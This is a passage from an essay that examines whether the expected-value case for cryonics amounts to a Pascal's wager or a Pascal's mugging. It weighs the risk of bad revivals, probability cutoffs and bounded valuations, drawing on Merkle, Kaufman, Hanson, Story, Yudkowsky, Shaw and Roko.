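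The high mean gain of $18 million comes from very long lives. niplav models years lived after revival as a lognormal distribution with a median of about 1,300 and a mean of 32,000. This distribution has a long tail of high values, so the longest-lived 1% of revived patients each live more than about 470,000 years and account for nearly 60% of all the expected years. niplav meant to leave out astronomically valuable futures, but the tail includes some of them. If every revived patient lived 1,300 years, the mean gain would fall to well under $1 million, though it would probably still be positive.

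Discounting has an even stronger effect. niplav quotes a 2009 calculation in which Hanson values a year of life at $100,000 and discounts at 2% a year from revival. A life of any length is then worth at most $5 million. He multiplies this by a 5% chance of revival and halves it, on the grounds that people only half identify with whoever wakes up. The result is $125,000, about the highest price of cryonics at the time.

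### Revival into a life worse than death

All these calculations give revival a positive value on average. Timwi wrote the 2011 post after a meeting in Cambridge where people defended cryonics by asking what there was to lose. Timwi answered that one might wake up as a slave with no opportunity for suicide. If that is possible, the dominance argument fails even when cryonics is free, because signing up could then turn out worse than doing nothing.

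Several commenters replied that a society able to revive frozen people would have cheaper sources of labour. Another disagreed, citing Hanson's work on emulated minds. Employers could copy these minds as fast as they needed workers, so wages would fall to about the cost of keeping one running. Minds with nothing else to sell might then offer ownership of themselves in exchange for survival.

niplav uses Hanson's work to argue the opposite. If free emulations work for bare subsistence, an owner gains nothing by enslaving them. Hanson also expects most emulations to be copies of fewer than a thousand highly capable people, which makes an ordinary cryonics patient a poor choice of worker. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone would revive patients for their labour, but a patient revived for some other reason could still wake up poor. niplav also concedes that the danger would be real if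 the law prevented companies from scanning living people but did not protect preserved ones.

Most disasters, such as a nuclear war or the collapse of civilisation, would leave nobody able to revive the patients. Such disasters lower the chance that cryonics works but don't add to the risk of a bad revival. That risk comes from futures in which someone can revive the patients but does not care about their welfare. In one of niplav's examples, an automated fund revives people because their contracts require it, then keeps them alive for centuries with nothing to do.

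Story, a philosopher, calls the general problem the trap objection. A person is in a trap if life has permanently stopped being worth living and they have lost the capacity to end it. He gives four examples:

- A patient wakes with incurable dementia, and advanced technology keeps her alive for centuries.
- A patient cannot adapt to a strange society, which prevents suicide.
- Researchers study a patient by barbaric methods and consider the specimen too valuable to lose.
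- A company runs a patient's mind on a computer at 1,000 times normal speed, so 50 years feel like 50,000 years of depression.

Shaw had answered the worry that immortality would be boring by saying that even immortals could kill themselves. Story's patients can't.

Story does not estimate how likely a trap is. He compares the decision to a choice between a bet that can neither win nor lose and a bet with unknown chances of winning or losing unknown amounts, and says the first is arguably safer. Being safer doesn't make it better, because someone who maximises expected value must still guess the odds, and may reasonably think that good revivals are much more likely than traps. Story's objection is strongest against the claim that a person who signs up has nothing to lose.

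Merkle replies to such fears that "Live" does not mean a long and miserable life. Medicine able to repair a cryopreserved patient should also be able to cure dementia and old age, and he says patients will stay in liquid nitrogen until doctors can restore full health of mind and body. This answers Story's dementia case, if the organisation keeps to the policy. It does not answer the other three cases, where the problem is how society treats the patient rather than the patient's health.

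Merkle expects members to find younger friends and fellow cryonicists alive when they wake after several decades. Adjusting would be harder after a longer wait. One of Timwi's commenters thought people from the 19th century would adapt to the present and be better off, but was less certain about people from the 11th.

Story gives little weight to promises from today's cryonics staff, who will probably be dead before anyone can revive their patients. A contract may outlast them. Alcor's 2012 agreement, which niplav quotes, makes revival depend on Alcor's good-faith judgement of the member's interests and lets members record their wishes. A member could, for instance, refuse to be revived as an emulation, though this would rule out one way of being revived. The contract does not protect members if someone else takes control of their brains.

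The chance of a bad revival may also differ between members, in which case no single figure will fit everybody. In *Cryonics Wager* (*International Journal of Philosophical Studies*, 2024), Shao argues that the danger depends partly on how future generations choose to treat the people they revive. Shao thinks talented and kind people run less risk than others, as do people with a weak view of personal identity. Paradoxically, the people best suited to cryonics might be the least keen on it.

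### How likely a bad revival must be

Suppose that the chance of revival is 5%, and take Kaufman's figures of $10,000 a year for a good revival and $300 for the cost. Suppose also that a bad revival is as bad as a good one is good. Merkle's table then needs a third column:

| | Good revival | Bad revival | No revival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign up | $9,700 | −$10,300 | −$300 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

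If b is the share of revivals that are bad, the expected value of signing up is

0.05 × [(1 − b) × 10,000 − b × 10,000] − 300 = 200 − 1,000b

Signing up is worth $200 a year if no revivals are bad. The value falls to zero when b, the share of revivals that are bad, reaches 20%, and above that signing up is the worse choice. At 20%, a new member has a 1% chance of waking to a life worse than death.

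The limit is much lower if a bad revival can be worse than a good one is good:

| How bad a bad revival is, compared with how good a good one is | Share of revivals that reverses the result | Chance for a new member |
|---|---|---|
| Equally | 20% | 1% |
| 10 times | 3.6% | 0.18% |
| 50 times | 0.8% | 0.04% |

Story's computer case belongs in the bottom row if each of its 50,000 bad years counts as much as one of Harris's 1,000 good years. A higher chance of revival raises the limits. If the chance is 50% instead of 5%, revivals as bad as the good ones are good reverse the result when they make up 47% of all revivals. But even if membership were free, that limit could not go above 50%.

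Anyone who justifies the price by the prospect of a very long life must also consider that a bad life could last just as long. niplav's simulation allows for this by letting a year of life have negative value. Its most extreme results were a loss of $39 billion and a gain of $20 billion, and both changed greatly between runs. niplav accepts that a more cautious person might first want to rule out futures in which revival is harmful.

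## Whether the argument is a Pascal's wager

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager*, a single section of Blaise Pascal's unfinished *Pensées* contains four separate arguments for betting on God. Three have close counterparts in the debate about cryonics, so the charge against Merkle depends partly on which one a critic has in mind.

### Pascal's arguments

In the simplest version of Pascal's argument, people who bet on God gain everything if God exists and are no worse off than anyone else if he doesn't. This is a dominance argument, like the one based on Merkle's outcome matrix. Pascal then imagines an opponent who answers, "I may perhaps wager too much". A religious life involves sacrifices, just as signing up for cryonics means losing the insurance money in Merkle's payoff matrix.

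Pascal replies by treating the bet as a gamble with a stake. He supposes that God is as likely to exist as not, and that betting on God means staking one life. A prize of two lives would make the bet fair, and a prize of three would make it foolish to refuse. With a stake of one life and a prize of three, the break-even probability c/V is one-third, which is below the assumed chance of one-half. This is an ordinary expected-value calculation of the same kind as Kaufman's.

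What philosophers usually call Pascal's wager replaces the three lives with "an infinity of an infinitely happy life". Let p be the probability that God exists, and let f₁, f₂ and f₃ be the finite values of the other outcomes:

Bet on God: p × ∞ + (1 − p) × f₁ = ∞

Bet against God: p × f₂ + (1 − p) × f₃ = a finite number

Every p above zero gives the same answer, so nobody needs to ask how likely God is.

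The infinite prize creates a problem for Pascal's argument even if one accepts that the prize is infinite. Half of infinity is still infinity, so tossing a coin and betting on God only if it lands heads is as good as betting outright. The same is true of any act that leaves some chance of ending up a believer, such as going out for a hamburger. The philosophers Duff and Hájek concluded that Pascal's premises don't favour betting on God over anything else. Cryonics would have the same problem if revival had infinite value, since a person who might sign up one day would have the same infinite expected value as a member. If the value is finite, tossing a coin to decide whether to join is worth only half as much as joining.

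Pascal also gives no evidence for God in this argument. He says that reason "can decide nothing here", so critics can assign God's existence as small a probability as they like. A strict atheist can set it at zero, and the infinite prize then adds nothing to the expected value of betting on God.

Without evidence, it is also hard to exclude other gods. Diderot remarked in 1746 that an imam could reason in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* mention Martin's "perverse master", a god who punishes the people who bet on him and rewards those who don't. If both gods might exist, betting on Pascal's could bring infinite gain or infinite loss, so the bet's expected value is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined. The philosopher George Schlesinger proposed that when several bets have infinite expectation, one should choose the most probable. But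 then probability matters again, although the infinite prize had seemed to make it irrelevant.

Pascal's mugging is a newer puzzle in which a tiny chance of a vast but finite payoff seems to oblige a person to pay a stranger. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a philosophy paper, credits the term to a 2007 post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong. In the best-known version, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009), a mugger asks Pascal for his wallet, whose contents are worth one happy day to Pascal. In return, the mugger promises to use magic to give him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days. Pascal puts the chance of this at 1 in 10 quadrillion, so the expected gain is 100 happy days, for the loss of one. If he had thought the chance smaller, the mugger could have promised more days.

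### The charge against cryonics

In a 2015 blog post, *How to live forever*, the biologist PZ Myers compares cryonics with Egyptian mummification and dismisses the payoff argument as a "technofetishist version of Pascal's Wager". He says that if a small chance of revival is better than none, one might as well spin anticlockwise three times while reciting the Lord's Prayer backwards, in case that teleports one into the future.

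The parody works against the claim that any chance is better than none, because that claim doesn't distinguish cryonics from magic. But it doesn't show that cryonics and magic have similar chances of working. Myers relies on other arguments for that. He thinks the procedure destroys the person as surely as mummification did, and he doubts that a future society would bother to revive the diseased brains it inherited. A cryobiologist who commented on the post added that researchers still don't know what allows some animals to survive freezing, and can't induce the ability in animals that lack it. This is evidence against reviving patients by thawing them, which Merkle doesn't expect to work either. It is weaker evidence against repairing them with future tools.

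A question posted on LessWrong by January 2021, *How is Cryo different from Pascal's Mugging?*, makes the charge without the ridicule. The poster asks why people who would refuse the mugger support cryonics, when both offer a very small chance of something extremely valuable for a fairly low fixed cost. One answer contrasted Harris's range of 0.23% to 15% for cryonics with the mugger's one in a quadrillion.

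A sceptic replied that Harris's 95% chance of dying with the brain intact was too optimistic, since accidents, strokes and Alzheimer's make up a quarter of deaths from major causes. Changing that figure to 75% lowers his overall estimate only from 15% to about 12%. The sceptic's more damaging criticism is that people who think a step is unlikely tend to write down a round number such as 20%, even if the true chance is a minute fraction of 1%. If Harris did that for even one step, his overall estimate could be far too high. The survey of neuroscientists partly protects against this error for preservation, but there is much less evidence about whether anyone will build the tools for revival.

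One commenter on Timwi's 2011 post objected to the calculation itself. The commenter wanted to live as long as possible and accepted that revival might bring a greatly extended life, but wrote that small chances of stupendous outcomes "fail to move me", even if the chance multiplied by the value of the outcome is greater than the cost. The commenter also wrote that one can "play the figures like a guitar" to get any answer.

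This version of the charge can apply even if the chance isn't tiny. If both the probability and the value are guesses, a result in favour of signing up may only reflect which guesses were chosen. For example, niplav's two sets of inputs gave products that differed by a factor of 639. But the same doubt applies to calculations that come out against cryonics, so it isn't by itself a reason not to sign up.

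### Merkle's and Yudkowsky's replies

Merkle replies in a single sentence. He notes that people have compared his analysis with Pascal's wager and says that it "avoids the logical problems that beset the latter", but he doesn't say which problems he means. The claim is fair for the payoff matrix but harder to defend for the outcome matrix, where any chance above zero that cryonics works is enough to favor signing up.

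Yudkowsky made the fuller case. Yudkowsky (2009), in *The Pascal’s Wager Fallacy Fallacy*, describes a conversation in which one person says that cryonics could bring a thousand more years of life and another asks whether that isn't a form of Pascal's wager. He thinks the second person is reasoning as follows:

- Cryonics has a large payoff.
- The argument for it would therefore work even if the probability were tiny.
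- The probability is therefore tiny.
- There is therefore no point in thinking about it.

Merkle's argument would still hold if the chance of revival were tiny, but it is a mistake to infer from this that the chance is tiny. Yudkowsky thinks Pascal's reasoning fails because the Christian God is extremely improbable and equally improbable gods offer the opposite reward for the same bet, not because the prize is large. He argues that cryonics has support that doesn't depend on its payoff. Revival should be possible if the brain stores memories in the way scientists now think, the cryonics organisations avoid catastrophe and technology keeps advancing. He admits that a patient might wake in a dystopia, but considers this too exotic to cancel out the good outcomes.

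This is a good answer to someone who rejects cryonics only because the payoff is large. It does not address Myers's objection, which starts from what the procedure does to the brain, or Kaufman's, who listed things that could go wrong and estimated a 1 in 567 chance that cryonics works.

Yudkowsky also goes too far in arguing that large payoffs aren't what is wrong with Pascal's wager. He begins his post by claiming that if an infinite future is possible, cutting oneself off from it outweighs any finite mistake. Like Pascal's conclusion, this holds at any probability above zero. He later concedes that Pascal's wager is "actually a serious problem" for people who give lower probabilities to hypotheses that take longer to describe. A short description can specify an enormous number, so the possible payoffs grow much faster than their probabilities shrink. A payoff of a thousand years doesn't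 have this problem, because it stays the same size however sceptical the listener is.

Other defenders say openly that their case depends on the odds. The economist David Friedman, an Alcor member, says in *Low Probability Gambles* that membership is worth the price at a 10% chance of success but not at 0.01%, and that he probably can't know which is closer to the truth. BioEdge's *The Ice Age cometh* reports a similar argument from the Oslo philosopher Ole Martin Moen, that the potential value is very big and the chance is "non-negligible, even if small".

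### Shaw's Cryonic Wager

Shaw, by contrast, accepts the comparison. So does IEET's *The Transhumanist Wager*, an essay that sets Pascal's wager beside a cryonics wager in order to explain the case for defeating death. Shaw quotes Pascal's argument that the gambler has nothing to lose and puts "cryonics works" in the place of "God is". Oblivion replaces hell, and $80,000 replaces a life of religious observance. He then tests this Cryonic Wager against the objections to Pascal that the philosophers William Lycan and George Schlesinger had collected:

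| Objection to Pascal | Shaw's answer for cryonics |
|---|---|
| Nobody can believe at will | Members don't have to believe that it will work |
| God would not reward a mercenary believer | Motives make no difference |
| The probability is infinitesimal | Safe thawing within a few centuries sounds quite plausible |
| The believer's life may be based on a lie | Cryonics involves no particular way of life |
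| Believers must give up sin | Members can be as bad as they like if they pay the fees |
| Faith may require martyrdom | Cryonics doesn't |
| There may be other gods | People can sign up whichever god they believe in |

Most of these answers work, because the objections are about religious belief and cryonics requires only paperwork and money. The last one does not address why rival gods are a problem for Pascal, which is that they offer opposite payoffs for the same bet. The equivalent in cryonics is a future that revives patients and mistreats them. Shaw does consider one opposite payoff, that God might refuse to admit people to heaven because they had tried to escape death, but he calls this a very slim risk and worth taking.

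Shaw also borrows the wrong passage from Pascal. It assumes that the gambler loses nothing, but Shaw's gambler loses $80,000. He could answer this objection with his claim that the potential benefits are "virtually infinite", but that would make the probability irrelevant. However, he also says that the wager is attractive to a rational humanist even without the prospect of eternal life. In that case it is an ordinary bet, and a person needs some idea of the odds before taking it, but Shaw says only that the chance is slim.

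### Ignoring small chances

Roko answered the charge by ignoring long-term outcomes below a certain probability. In *Rationality, Cryonics and Pascal's Wager*, he used dice to set the odds he would accept. To wake up in a society as good as the Culture, the utopia of Iain M. Banks's novels, he would spend 5% of his income and time on a chance as low as two sixes in a row, or 1 in 36. For the best future he could imagine, he would accept four sixes, which he rounded to 1 in 1,000. Below that, he wrote, no heaven or hell, however extreme, would matter to him. His own estimate of 22.8% was far above this cutoff, and he said he would give up on cryonics if someone convinced him that the chance was below it. Kaufman's estimate of 1 in 567 is also above the cutoff, but his later estimate of 1 in 1,500 is below it.

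A reader replied that this explained why Pascal's wager doesn't persuade Roko, but not why it shouldn't. People often act on much smaller chances. Another reader pointed out that health and safety decisions involve risks of one in a million, and Friedman gives the example of putting on a seat belt.

Friedman also describes going back upstairs to get his medallion, which tells medical staff to call Alcor, before a ten-minute walk to post a letter. He argues that if joining was worth the price, fetching the medallion is worthwhile whenever he values the effort at less than the price of membership multiplied by the chance of dying on the walk. If membership costs $100,000 and he would climb the stairs for ten cents, a chance of death above 1 in a million is enough. Anyone who ignored every chance below 1 in 1,000 would never fetch the medallion for such a walk.

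One commenter suggested that human probability estimates might become too inaccurate to use at 1 in 1,000. Another answered that people have to decide somehow, and asked why zero would be any more accurate than 1 in 10,000.

The cutoff can also give different answers depending on how one describes the outcome, a weakness of thresholds that the EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* points out. Suppose the chance of revival is 1 in 567, divided equally between repair of the original brain and emulation on a computer. Each has a chance of 1 in 1,134, so Roko's rule ignores both, although their combined chance is above the cutoff. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore*, a LessWrong post that proposes a formal way to set such a threshold, concedes that some arbitrariness remains.

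Another of Roko's readers reinterpreted the rule as a limit on value. Refusing a bet at odds worse than 1 in 1,000 makes sense if the prize is worth no more than 1,000 times the stake. For cryonics, V would then be at most 1,000 times c, so the break-even probability would be at least 1 in 1,000. This limit is easier to defend than a probability cutoff because splitting revival into repair and emulation no longer changes the result, and a bet that costs ten cents can still be worth taking at much longer odds.

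### Reversing the bet

*Near-mode cryonics: A thought experiment*, another LessWrong post, reverses the gamble. An honest God who can see the future offers someone a cheque. In return, God will kill them immediately if and only if they would have been revived had they signed up for cryonics and died this year. How large would the cheque have to be for them to accept?

Suppose a person who puts the chance of revival at 5% is offered a cheque for $100,000. Accepting the cheque brings the money for certain and a 5% chance of death. Turning down cryonics is similar, because it saves about $100,000 and gives up a 5% chance of life. Someone who turns down both cryonics and the cheque therefore seems inconsistent.

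But people who decline both cryonics and the cheque may be consistent. Declining cryonics on these terms implies that they value revival at less than $2 million, since 5% of $2 million is $100,000. Declining the cheque implies that they value their present life at more than $2 million. They can hold both valuations because they know their present life and the people in it, and know almost nothing about life after revival. The post itself lists the type and length of life among the differences between the two cases.

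The reversed bet reveals more about the probability people assign to cryonics working. Someone who thinks it has one chance in a quadrillion should take the cheque even if it is for one cent. If they value their life at $10 million, the expected loss is a millionth of a cent. Anyone who hesitates probably thinks the chance is higher than that, or distrusts calculations of this kind.

One commenter said that "the proper response to Pascal's mugging is to not calculate", whichever way round the bet is. This policy is sensible against muggers, who can raise the promise to match any doubt. Any number of them might also turn up, as an answer to the 2021 question pointed out, so a person who pays one should probably pay many. Cryonics is a single bet, and its payoff does not increase when the buyer becomes more sceptical. A person who refuses to calculate must also still decide whether to sign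 up, and in practice the refusal means not doing so.

### Whether the probability still matters

An argument is Pascalian to the extent that its conclusion doesn't depend on the probability of the prize. This is a better test than the size of the prize. Merkle's outcome matrix, which leaves out cost, is Pascalian by this test, though it is closer to Pascal's claim that the gambler has nothing to lose than to his argument from an infinite prize.

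Kaufman's version is not Pascalian. In *How Likely Is Cryonics To Work?*, he asks whether supporters think the payoff is so high that "the small probability doesn't matter". With his values it does matter. At his own estimate of 1 in 567, he would have to value certain revival at more than $170,100 a year before signing up. Larger values make the probability less and less important:

| Value of certain revival | Break-even probability | Sign up at 1 in 567? | Sign up at 1 in a million? |
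|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 a year | 1 in 33 | No | No |
| $1 million a year | 1 in 3,333 | Yes | No |
| $1 billion a year | 1 in 3.3 million | Yes | Yes |

As the value grows without limit, the break-even probability falls towards zero, and eventually any estimate above zero is enough to justify signing up. The LessWrong discussion *Even if the probability of being revived is sub-1%* explicitly includes this argument, saying that signing up is "worth every penny" at those odds because it results in immortality. One participant replied that immortality seemed very valuable but not infinitely so.

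Kaufman's willingness to pay has a ceiling, but a value based on years of life need not. Suppose that each year is worth $100,000 and that cryonics costs $100,000 in total. The break-even probability then depends on how long the new life lasts and on whether later years count for less:

| Years of life after revival | All years count equally | Later years discounted at 2% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2% | 3.2% |
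| 1,000 | 0.1% | 2% |
| 1 million | 0.0001% | 2% |

If all years count equally, a long enough life justifies signing up however small the chance of success. Hanson's calculation discounts later years, so a revived life is worth at most $5 million, no matter how long it lasts. The break-even probability therefore never falls below 2%, and the chance of success always matters.

Each extra year can also add less value than the last without the total reaching a ceiling. Suppose that every tenfold increase beyond one year adds the same amount of value. A million years is then worth only twice as much as 1,000 years, so the break-even probability falls by half instead of by a factor of 1,000. It still approaches zero as the new life gets longer, but that life would have to last 10³⁰⁰⁰ years for the probability to be 1,000 times lower than for a 1,000-year life.

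Long lives may also be less likely than short ones. If a life ten times as long is ten times less probable, it adds no more to the expected value. A similar answer to the mugger, described on the EA Forum, is that the chance that anyone can affect 10ⁿ people is roughly 1 in 10ⁿ, so bigger threats gain the mugger nothing. It's less clear that years of life should follow the same rule. Friedman, for example, expects that medicine able to revive a patient could also cure ageing, so on his view a very long life is not much less likely than revival. Yet he would not pay for a 0.01% chance, which implies that he values even near-immortality at less than 10,000 times the price.
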